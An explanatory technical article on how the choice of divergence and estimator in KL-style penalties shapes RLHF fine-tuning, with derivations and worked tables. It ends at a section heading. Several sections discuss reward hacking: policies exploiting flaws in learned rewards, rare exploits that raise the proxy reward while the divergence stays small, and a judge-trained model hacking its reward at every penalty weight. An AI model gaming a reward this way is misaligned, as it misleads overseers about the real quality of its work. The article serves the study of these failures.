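# How the choice of divergence and its estimator shapes what fine-tuning is allowed to change

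## What is a penalty on drift from a reference model?

A penalty on drift from a reference model is a term in a language model's training objective that grows as the model moves away from an earlier, frozen copy of itself. Developers use it during fine-tuning, the stage after pretraining in which they adjust a model that already writes fluent text so that it follows instructions or solves problems. The penalty is usually a divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and most often the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. No training program can compute the divergence exactly for a language model, so programs estimate it from a small sample of answers. The changes that the penalty limits therefore depend on which divergence the developer picks, how the program estimates it, and where the estimate enters the training.

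### From token probabilities to rewards

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and on the tokens so far, and the sampling program draws one. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities along the way:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁ … y_{T−1})

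An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. Logarithms turn this product into a sum with one term per token, which is why log-probabilities appear in almost every formula on the subject. Because a model gives each answer a probability, it can be treated as a probability distribution over answers. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy and written π. The frozen copy is the reference model, π_ref.

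Fine-tuning by reward repeats a loop. The model answers a prompt, some procedure scores the answer, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The procedure can be a program for a maths problem, where it compares the result with the known solution. No such program exists for helpfulness or tone, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict human judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how this method produced InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. People first wrote demonstrations for the model to imitate. Labellers then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A reward model learned from these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored more highly.

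A learned reward is a rough guide even for answers similar to those it was trained on. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the preferences of labelers in their training set 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. There is little reason to trust the reward for very different answers, because most of the ranked answers came from the model before reinforcement learning and scores far from them are extrapolations. Optimising for high scores tends to find answers whose extrapolated scores are too high. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the result over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it stood for improves and then declines.

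The failure can be crude. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue passages from novels, with a classifier of positive product reviews as the reward. Without a penalty on drift, the model continued one romantic passage with "These These These sound flowed instantly", followed by a run of "easily". The classifier had learned to tell good reviews from bad ones, which did not require it to give incoherent text a low score.

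### The objective and its best policy

The standard remedy is to subtract the drift from the reward. For one prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E_π[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

R(x, y) is the reward for answer y, E_π[·] is the average over answers drawn from the policy, and β is a positive number that sets the price of drift relative to reward. Training averages J over a set of prompts. KL comes in two directions:

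reverse KL: KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

forward KL: KL(π_ref‖π) = E_ref[log(π_ref(y | x) / π(y | x))]

Reverse KL, which the objective above uses, averages over the policy's own answers, while forward KL averages over the reference model's answers (E_ref). Both are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, but they generally give different numbers. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses the forward direction. As Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) point out in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, maximum-likelihood training on a dataset minimises forward KL with the data distribution in place of π_ref.

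The best policy under J has a closed form, and the derivation is short. Writing out the reverse KL and pulling −β to the front gives

J(π) = −β · E_π[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) − R(x, y)/β]

Now define a new distribution, the reference reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The last two terms in the bracket then equal −log π*(y | x) − log Z(x), and the objective becomes

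J(π) = −β · KL(π‖π*) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising KL(π‖π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the best policy is π* itself. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, the exponential of the reward as the evidence, and π* as the posterior.

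To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and β is 0.5. In each row below, the correct answers keep the same probabilities relative to each other as in the reference model, as do any wrong answers.

| Policy | Average reward | Reverse KL (nats) | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|
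| Stays at the reference | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Optimum π* | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Always correct | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

(KL is measured in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm.) At this β, a perfectly accurate model scores no higher on the penalized objective than the unchanged reference model. A lower β moves the optimum towards perfect accuracy.

Under this formula, the odds between any two answers are their reference odds multiplied by exp((R₁ − R₂)/β), where R₁ and R₂ are their rewards, so two answers with the same reward keep their reference odds. This matters most when the reward only distinguishes right from wrong. Without a penalty, a policy that always repeats one correct solution scores as well as one that finds many. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the penalty as a way to pick one target from all these equally good policies. As β shrinks,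 π* approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers, which keep their relative probabilities.

The same formula also limits how much fine-tuning can raise an output's probability. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, derives two such limits: π* gives no probability to an output that the reference could never produce, and with a 0/1 reward it raises no output's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β). The second limit depends heavily on β. When β is 0.5, the factor is about 7. At 0.1 it is about 22,000, enough to raise the probability of a correct answer that the reference gives once in a million tries to roughly 2%. At 0.01 the factor has 44 digits, so the limit has no practical effect.

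All this describes the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. Ziegler and colleagues could check this in their review-classifier task, where they knew the reward exactly. They approximated π* by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. After two million training samples, their policies still earned clearly less reward than π* at the same KL, though longer training closed most of the gap.

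### Divergence, estimator, gradient

The phrase "a KL penalty" covers three choices. The first is the divergence, which determines which changes the penalty would discourage, and how strongly, if a program could compute it. The options include reverse KL, forward KL and other f-divergences. If the chosen divergence gives a change little weight, the penalty will do little to discourage it, however well the rest of the system works.

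Reverse KL is an average over every possible answer, and there are usually too many to enumerate. In the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 allow more than 10¹¹² possibilities. Programs therefore sample answers from the policy and compute an estimate of the divergence from each. The most direct estimator is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref), known as k1; two alternatives, k2 and k3, are also in use. All of these estimates depend on which answers are sampled. If the policy gives a certain answer once in 100,000 draws, a batch of 512 will miss it more than 99% of the time, and the penalty for that batch will not include whatever training has done to that answer.

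Another choice, and the easiest to overlook, is how to compute the penalty's gradient, which gives the direction in which training moves the weights. The weights affect an average over the policy's own answers in two ways, by setting the log-ratio at each answer and by setting how often each answer is sampled. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, in which case the optimiser makes heavily penalised answers rarer. Or it can add the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and differentiate it there. Automatic differentiation then accounts for the weights' effect on the log-ratio but misses their effect on how often each answer is sampled, because it cannot differentiate through sampling.

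*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that when samples come from the current policy, using k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient of reverse KL on average, while using it in the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero. A developer who put k1 in the loss would therefore see an accurate KL estimate on the training dashboard, even though the penalty, on average, did nothing to keep the model close to the reference.

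### From melodies to reasoning models

The idea is older than large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a small recurrent network that had learned to write melodies from data, and used reinforcement learning to teach it rules of music theory. They kept a frozen copy of the network as the reference and maximised the reward divided by a constant c, minus the reverse KL. Up to scale, this is the objective above with c in place of β. They distrusted the reward because hand-written rules capture only part of what makes a melody pleasing, so they wanted the network to learn mostly from data and to use the rules to correct it.

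Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 and to rewards learned from people, subtracting β · log(π/π_ref) from the reward. They used the penalty to keep the output varied, to hold the policy near the range where the reward model was valid, and, in the style tasks, to keep the text coherent, which they had not asked labelers to judge. A bug showed that the penalty could keep text fluent without keeping its content acceptable. The bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so training sought the lowest-rated text while still holding the model near natural language. The resulting model wrote fluent, sexually explicit continuations of any passage, however innocent.

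In the same experiments, runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different values of KL, so β alone did not determine how far the model drifted. For some tasks the team therefore adjusted β during training to hit a target KL, 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment.

InstructGPT kept a per-token penalty in the reward and used the model trained on demonstrations as the reference. The stated purpose was to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Performance on public language benchmarks still dropped, and the developers mixed some of the original pretraining objective back in to restore it. One likely reason for the drop is that training computed the drift only on its own prompts, which came from users of OpenAI's interface, so the penalty did not directly cover changes in the model's behaviour on other kinds of text.

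*DeepSeekMath* (2024) moved the KL penalty from the reward into the loss, which changed the gradient. The paper introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that draws a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer by how its reward compares with the rest of the group. A penalty inside the reward would also enter that comparison, and *DeepSeekMath* gives avoiding this complication as its reason for adding the KL term to the loss.

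According to Lambert's book, current to September 2026, most systems trained on human feedback still use a KL penalty against a reference model. Many reasoning models, including Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1, have dropped it. These models train on checkable answers, and a checker is harder to exploit than a learned reward. Their training runs are also longer, and without the penalty the policy can explore further from its starting point.

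The case for a penalty is stronger in principle when the reward is learned, but a penalty does not guarantee protection against reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without the quality they stand for. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a test in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained against the scores of a language-model judge, with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and with no penalty. When the researchers evaluated the results with a stronger judge that was not used in training, they found similar reward hacking at every setting. The test covers only one pairing of model and judge, though the researchers note that Gao and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from the penalty in a comparable experiment in 2023.

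## Which changes does each divergence charge for?

Suppose a reference model has four possible answers to a prompt, A to D, and training turns it into one of two policies. Policy 1 almost stops giving B, a common answer, and gives A instead. Policy 2 gives D one time in ten, up from one in a thousand under the reference, and gives A correspondingly less often.

| Answer | Reference | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
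|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.899 | 0.501 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.100 |

Policy 1 has lost an old behaviour and Policy 2 has gained a nearly new one. The table below gives the size of each change under five divergences. Chi-squared divergence averages (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference model's answers. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of the KL divergences from π and from π_ref to the midpoint of the two distributions. Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some answers to others.

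| Divergence | Policy 1 (B dropped) | Policy 2 (D raised) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Forward KL | 1.47 | 0.10 |
| Chi-squared | 0.45 | 9.8 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Reverse KL penalizes dropping B and raising D almost equally. Under forward KL, the penalty for dropping B is 14 times the penalty for raising D. Under chi-squared, the penalty for raising D is 22 times the penalty for dropping B.

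### Where the numbers come from

Reverse KL sums π · log(π/π_ref) over the answers. In Policy 1, C and D are unchanged and add nothing. B adds 0.001 × log(0.001/0.30), which is −0.006, and A adds 0.899 × log(0.899/0.60), which is 0.364. B's term is close to zero because reverse KL weights each answer's log ratio by the policy's probability of giving that answer, and Policy 1 hardly ever gives B. The penalty for losing B appears in A's term instead, because A gained the probability that B lost. In Policy 2, D adds 0.100 × log(100), or 0.461, and A's fall subtracts 0.090.

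A reverse KL penalty against the reference penalises dropping B about as much as making D a hundred times more common, even though B's own term is tiny. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) discuss a different case in *TMPO*, a method for training image generators. They argue that ordinary reward maximisation behaves like reverse KL and that "dropping a mode incurs no direct gradient penalty", where a mode is a peak in the distribution. The reverse KL penalty for dropping B is limited, though. If Policy 1 gave B once in a million tries instead of once in a thousand, reverse KL would still be about 0.36, so the penalty barely distinguishes a rare answer from one that never appears.

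Forward KL sums π_ref · log(π_ref/π) over the answers, so the weights come from the reference. B keeps its weight of 0.30 however rarely the policy gives it, and adds 0.30 × log(300), or 1.711. A subtracts 0.243, which brings the total to 1.47. If B had fallen to one in a million, the total would have been 3.54, and it grows without limit as B's probability approaches zero. In Policy 2, D has a weight of only 0.001, so its hundredfold rise subtracts 0.005. Nearly all of the 0.10 total comes from A's modest fall from 0.60 to 0.501. Forward KL would be almost the same if the probability had gone to any other rare answer.

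A chi-squared term is (π − π_ref)²/π_ref, the squared change divided by the reference probability. In Policy 1, A and B both change by 0.299, so A's term is 0.149 and B's is 0.298. In Policy 2, A and D both change by 0.099, but A's term is 0.016 because its reference probability is 0.60, while D's term is 9.801 because its reference probability is 0.001.

### The price of new and of lost behaviour

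All five divergences belong to one family. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, define an f-divergence by a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) · f(u(y)), where u(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y)

The ratio u is 1 for an answer whose probability has not changed, close to 0 for one that the policy has nearly stopped giving, and large for one that the reference seldom gave but the policy now gives much more often. The choice of f determines the penalty for each value of u.

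Different functions f can give the same divergence. The average of u under the reference is always 1, so adding a multiple of u − 1 to f changes the individual terms but not their sum. The table uses the version of each f that has zero slope at u = 1, for which no term is negative. This version also divides the total more sensibly. In Policy 1, B, the answer that disappeared, accounts for 0.293 of the total reverse KL of 0.358.

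| Divergence | f(u) | Cost per unit of lost probability, as u falls to 0 | Cost per unit of new probability, as u grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u − u + 1 | 1 | log u − 1 |
| Forward KL | u − 1 − log u | no limit | 1 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 1 | about u |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)] | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Total variation | ½ · abs(u − 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The third column is f(0). An answer whose probability falls to zero adds f(0) times its reference probability to the divergence. The last column is f(u)/u, the amount added per unit of probability that the policy puts on answers the reference hardly ever produced. This is because an answer's term, π_ref · f(u), equals π · f(u)/u.

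The last column matters most when the reward is unreliable. Suppose training moves 10% of the policy's probability onto a piece of text that exploits a flaw in the reward model, and takes it evenly from everything else. If the reference produces that text once in a thousand samples, the penalty is about 0.37 under reverse KL, 0.10 under forward KL and 9.8 under chi-squared. If the reference produces it once in a billion samples, the penalties are about 1.7, 0.11 and ten million. As the text becomes rarer under the reference, the forward KL penalty barely changes, the reverse KL penalty grows logarithmically, and the chi-squared penalty grows in proportion to the rarity. This is why several researchers have tried chi-squared against over-optimisation, often mixed with reverse KL.

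Jensen–Shannon and total variation have limits in both columns. The penalty for any change is at most log 2 (about 0.69) under Jensen–Shannon and 1 under total variation, so a large enough reward will outweigh it. With reverse KL, forward KL or chi-squared, the penalty for at least one direction of change has no upper limit.

A single parameter, α, connects several of these divergences. Belousov and Peters (2018), in *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement*, use

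f_α(u) = (u^α − 1 − α(u − 1)) / (α(α − 1))

In their numbering, α = 2 gives half the chi-squared divergence, the limit at α = 1 is reverse KL, and the limit at α = 0 is forward KL. The penalty for losing an answer is 1/α per unit of probability lost when α is positive, and is unbounded otherwise. The penalty per unit of new probability approaches 1/(1 − α) when α is below 1, and is unbounded when α is 1 or more. Raising α therefore reduces the penalty for losing answers and increases the penalty for adding new ones. At α = ½, halfway between the two KLs, both penalties are 2, and the divergence in the four-answer example is 0.59 for Policy 1 and 0.17 for Policy 2. Wang and colleagues use the opposite numbering, with reverse KL at 0 and forward KL at 1.

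The choice of divergence matters little for small changes. Near u = 1, every smooth f is approximately a parabola, so every smooth f-divergence is close to a multiple of chi-squared, as Belousov and Peters point out. If a policy moves one percentage point from A to B, to 0.59 and 0.31, reverse and forward KL are both 0.00025 and chi-squared is 0.0005. The divergences stop being roughly proportional only when some answer's probability changes by a large factor. A rare answer such as D can become ten times more common by gaining less than one percentage point.

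### The best policy under each penalty

A price list does not determine what a model will do, because the reward also counts. The objective is now

J_f(π) = E_π[R(y)] − β · D_f(π‖π_ref)

for a fixed prompt. To find the policy that maximises it, consider adding a little probability to one answer y. Each unit adds R(y) to the average reward and β · f′(u(y)) to the penalty, where f′ is the slope of f. Probabilities must sum to one, so any addition has to come from another answer. At the best policy no such transfer helps, which means that reward minus marginal penalty is the same number, λ, for every answer that the policy still gives:

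R(y) − β · f′(u(y)) = λ

Solving for u gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹((R(y) − λ)/β)

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse function of f′ and λ takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, state the result in this form for every f whose slope has an inverse and is undefined at zero.

That last condition determines whether the best policy can give an answer zero probability. For both KLs and for Jensen–Shannon, the slope of f tends to minus infinity at zero, so the best policy never reduces an answer's probability to zero, however low its reward. For chi-squared, the slope at zero is finite, so the best policy gives zero probability to an answer whose reward is low enough.

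For the three main divergences the best policies are:

reverse KL: π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((R(y) − λ)/β)

forward KL: π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − R(y)), with λ above the highest reward

chi-squared: π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, 1 + (R(y) − λ)/(2β))

The reverse KL line is the formula from the previous section, with λ taking the place of Z(x). The forward KL line comes from f(u) = −log u, whose slope is −1/u. Its λ generally has to be found numerically, so *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) calls the solution implicit. The chi-squared line is linear in the reward. As long as no answer's probability reaches zero, its λ is the reference model's average reward, so answers gain or lose probability in proportion to how far their rewards are above or below that average.

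The α family covers cases between and beyond these divergences. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives the best policy as the reference probability times [1 + (α − 1)(R − λ)/β] raised to the power 1/(α − 1), cut off at zero when α is above 1. As α approaches 1, this factor becomes the exponential found with reverse KL. Belousov and Peters describe the extremes for a reference that gives all options equal probability. With a very negative α, the best option gets most of the probability and the others split the rest almost equally. With a very large α, the policy gives the worst options zero probability and the others nearly equal probability.

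Unlike all of these, total variation has a slope that takes only two values, −½ and ½. The penalty therefore rises by β for each unit of probability moved from one answer to a better one, however much has already moved. An answer that is worse than the best one by more than β loses all its probability to the best one, and an answer that is worse by less than β loses none.

In all three formulas, u depends on an answer only through its reward, so equally rewarded answers keep their reference odds under all three, not just under reverse KL. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that neither direction of KL, at any β, raises the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common correct one. If A and B were both correct in the four-answer example, A would stay exactly twice as likely as B under either KL.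 Policy 1 would then never be the best policy, even under reverse KL, which penalizes B's final disappearance so lightly.

### One rare answer, several penalties

D now has a reward of 1, and the other three answers have a reward of 0. The reference model rarely produces D, which could be a correct solution or an exploit; the mathematics is the same either way. The table shows D's probability under the best policy and the β at which that probability would reach one half.

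| Divergence | D at β = 1 | D at β = 0.1 | β at which D reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.27% | 96% | 0.14 |
| Forward KL | 3.2% | 90% | 0.50 |
| Chi-squared | 0.15% | 0.6% | 0.001 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 84% | over 99.9% | 1.8 |

Under reverse KL, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the factor on D's odds, e^(1/β), from 2.7 to about 22,000. Chi-squared multiplies D's probability by about 1 + 1/(2β), so the same reduction raises the factor only from 1.5 to 6. Wu and colleagues list a function that combines the two divergences, u log u + (u − 1)², which gives D a probability of about 0.5% when β is 0.1. The chi-squared part still limits the increase, and the logarithm keeps any answer's probability from falling to zero.

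Forward KL gives D more probability than reverse KL does at β = 1, but less at β = 0.1. It penalizes added probability only lightly, so D can rise even when β is large. At β = 1, D's probability ends at the square root of its reference value. But the penalty for lowering an answer's probability rises ever more steeply as that probability approaches zero, so the answers with zero reward always keep some. When β is small, their combined probability is about β, which is 10% at β = 0.1 and 1% at β = 0.01. Under reverse KL at β = 0.01, it would be less than 10⁻⁴⁰.

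The difference grows as D becomes rarer. Suppose the reference gave D once in a billion tries, and β is 0.1. Reverse KL would hold D to about 0.002%, and chi-squared to six in a billion, but forward KL would still let it reach 90%. GX-Chen and colleagues work out the limiting case, in which the highest reward belongs to an answer that the reference never gives. Under a forward KL penalty, unlike reverse KL, the best policy can still give that answer a positive probability. A language model gives every string of tokens some probability, so the limiting case does not arise in practice, but the one-in-a-billion case is close to it. Forward KL is therefore a weak defence against a flawed reward for answers that the reference rarely gives, which is where a learned reward is least trustworthy.

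The last column of the table also shows that β has no common scale across divergences. To hold D at 50%, a developer would need a β about 500 times larger with forward KL than with chi-squared. Papers can also scale the same divergence differently. Belousov and Peters include a factor of ½ in their chi-squared that Wang and colleagues leave out, and the Jensen–Shannon function in Wang and colleagues' table is twice the one used here. An experiment that swaps one divergence for another and keeps β fixed therefore alters both the kind of change the penalty discourages and how strict the penalty is overall. A fairer comparison varies β for each divergence and compares policies that reach the same reward, or plots the whole trade-off between reward and whatever the developer wants to preserve.

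### Where "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" come from

Much of the literature describes reverse KL as "mode-seeking", meaning that it settles on some of a distribution's peaks, and forward KL as "mass-covering", meaning that it spreads over all of them. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write that the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL theoretically forces a policy to converge on a single high-probability solution, and they propose forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties to keep solutions varied. Their experiments favour those penalties, but the theory may not explain the results, because the two phrases come from a different problem.

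That problem is fitting a simple model to a complicated target. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) defines both terms by whether the fitted distribution captures one peak of the target or all of them, and *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) credits the observation to Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook on machine learning. For example, a target might have two equal, narrow peaks, centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A model that can only produce a single bell curve cannot match this target, and the divergence determines which curve counts as the best fit.

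| Fitted curve | Reverse KL to the target | Forward KL from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, on one peak | 0.69 | 35 |
| Wide, across both peaks | 5.8 | 1.1 |

Minimising reverse KL selects the narrow curve. The wide one puts much of its probability between the peaks, where the target has almost none, and reverse KL penalises this heavily. Minimising forward KL selects the wide curve, because the narrow one gives almost no probability to half of the target.

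Both compromises arise only because the model is too simple to match the target. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (2021) links the contrast to models with little expressive capability, particularly those that cannot have several peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this by fitting two kinds of model to a two-peaked target. A bell curve shows the textbook behaviour. A model with a separately adjustable probability for each outcome recovers both peaks with either KL, since each divergence reaches zero only at the target itself. A large language model is much closer to this flexible model, at least for a short answer to a single prompt.

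A second difference would remain even if language models were as inflexible as bell curves. The fitting problem measures the divergence between the model and its target, whereas a penalty measures it between the model and the reference, which is not the target. With a reverse KL penalty, the target is π*, the reference reweighted by the reward, so any mode-seeking would be toward the peaks of π*, which can be quite different from those of the reference.

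With a forward KL penalty there is no fixed target at all. GX-Chen and colleagues prove this by comparing two slopes. If training were minimising forward KL from some target h, the pull on each answer's probability would be h(y)/π(y). The actual pull, from the reward and the penalty together, is R(y) + β · π_ref(y)/π(y). Setting the two equal, up to a constant c that applies to every answer, gives

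h(y) = (R(y) + c) · π(y) + β · π_ref(y)

This "target" contains the current policy, so it moves whenever the policy does, except in the trivial case where all rewards are equal. A forward KL penalty therefore does not have the mass-covering behaviour of a forward KL fit. A real forward KL fit to π* would require sampling answers from π* and training the model to imitate them. Nobody can sample from π* directly at scale, but GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that some existing methods, which train only on a model's high-reward answers, can be seen as approximations to this fit.

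The best policy then depends mostly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. Suppose two good answers have equal reference probabilities of 0.5 and rewards of 1 and 0.9, and β is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value. Reverse KL gives the slightly worse answer a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, while forward KL gives it 0.5%. Forward KL preserves more, and the difference would be visible over thousands of samples, but few people would call a policy that puts 99.5% of its probability on one answer mass-covering. A theorem in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) generalises the pattern from answers to strategies, which the paper defines as groups of answers whose probabilities training raises and lowers together. Under a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty, the best policy puts nearly all its probability on one strategy once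 the gap between the best and second-best reward is large enough relative to β. The theorem doesn't apply when two strategies tie for the highest reward.

At a higher β, reverse KL can also keep several peaks. One of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations has a fairly common group of outcomes with a reward of 0.75 and a rarer group with a reward of 1. Under reverse KL, two outcomes end up equally likely when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their reference log-probabilities, here 0.25/1.90, or 0.13. Near that value, the policy produces both groups. As this formula predicts, the trained policies preferred the common group at β = 0.15 and the rarer, higher-reward group at β = 0.10.

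All of a language model's probabilities depend on the same weights, so training cannot set each one freely and may be unable to reach π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* considers this case for rewards of 0 and 1 and predicts that a small β will then favour narrow policies. Suppose training can reach only two policies. One is broad, gives correct answers 99% of the time and has a reverse KL of 1 nat from the reference. The other repeats a few safe solutions, is correct 99.9% of the time and has a reverse KL of 5 nats. The narrow policy's average reward is 0.009 higher and its penalty is 4β larger, so training favours it whenever β is below about 0.002. With a β of 0.001, any accuracy gain above 0.4 percentage points would outweigh the larger penalty.

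## Can behaviour change badly while the divergence stays small?

Behaviour can change badly while the divergence stays small, because KL is an average and a behaviour that stays rare has little weight in it. Suppose a reference model gives a dangerous answer once in a million tries, and training makes that answer a thousand times more common while reducing the probability of every other answer by the same factor. A service that produces a million answers a day would then produce a thousand dangerous ones instead of one, yet the reverse KL would be only about 0.006 nats. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 and 10 nats in their experiments, at least a thousand times as much.

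When an answer's probability rises from a small value p to a much larger but still small value q, reverse KL is about q · (log(q/p) − 1). Chi-squared depends on the square of q/p, so it is about q²/p.

| Change in one answer | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million to one in a thousand | 0.006 | 1.0 |
| One in a million to one in a hundred | 0.08 | 100 |
| One in a billion to one in a thousand | 0.013 | 1,000 |

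The average also runs over prompts. If the policy drifts by 5 nats on a kind of prompt that accounts for one in 10,000 training examples, the average rises by 0.0005 nats.

Whether training makes such a change depends on the reward. Under a reverse KL penalty, raising an answer's probability from p to q increases the training objective if the answer's reward exceeds the average by more than β · (log(q/p) − 1). At β = 0.1, this threshold is about 0.6 for an answer that rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and about 1.3 for one that reaches the same probability from one in a billion. The threshold grows only with the logarithm of the answer's initial rarity, so the penalty won't prevent such changes if rewards grow faster than that as answers get rarer.

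### Heavy-tailed reward errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this formally. Training maximises a proxy reward, which the paper defines as the true utility plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while bell curves and exponential distributions are light-tailed. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a reverse KL as close to zero as one likes. If the utility itself is light-tailed, its average under these policies ends up no higher than under the reference. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" comes from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

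The construction uses a high threshold t and a constant c. It scales up the probabilities of all answers with rewards above t by the same factor, until they total c/t, and scales the rest down. The average reward rises by at least about c, because a share c/t of the answers now has a reward above t. The KL is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the probability that an answer from the reference has a reward above t. If the reward has a heavy tail under the reference, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t rises.

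As an example, let P(t) be 1/t³ for t above 1, and let c be 10.

| Threshold t | Policy exceeds t | Reference exceeds t | Gain in average reward | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10⁹ | 15 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10⁴ | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 15 | 0.002 | 10⁷ |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10⁶ | 1 in 10²¹ | 15 | 0.00003 | 10⁹ |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference in all but one answer in a million. If the tail were exponential instead, with P(t) = e^(−t), the same change would produce a divergence of close to 10 nats at any high threshold.

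With light tails, a small KL does limit the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof for rewards that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It starts from a standard inequality that holds for any function g of the answer:

E_π[g] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(g)]

Let g be s times the difference between the reward and its reference average, for some positive s. The last term then equals s²σ²/2, and dividing the inequality by s shows that the gain is at most KL/s + sσ²/2. Choosing s to minimise this bound gives a maximum gain of σ√(2 · KL). A policy with a KL of 0.006 nats can therefore gain at most 0.11 standard deviations. If the reward has a heavy tail, E_ref[exp(g)] is infinite for every s, so the inequality sets no limit.

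Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the utility of the best policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. The best policy weights each answer by exp(proxy/β), which is exp(utility/β) times exp(error/β). When error and utility are independent, the error factor doesn't interfere with selection for utility.

Light-tailed error is not enough unless it is also independent of utility. In one of their counterexamples, utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except for mediocre answers, those with utility between −1 and 1. These get a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Almost all answers with a very high proxy reward are then mediocre ones with large positive errors, so average utility cannot rise much above 1 however strict the selection. *On Goodhart's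 law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the gap between goal and measure is decisive. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

These results are about which policies exist, and training may not find those policies. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely both grow large if β is fixed. They are more worried about training that caps KL or adjusts β to keep KL at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once KL reaches the cap, a policy can still raise its proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme and offset the extra KL by making its ordinary answers worse.

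### What the tails look like in practice

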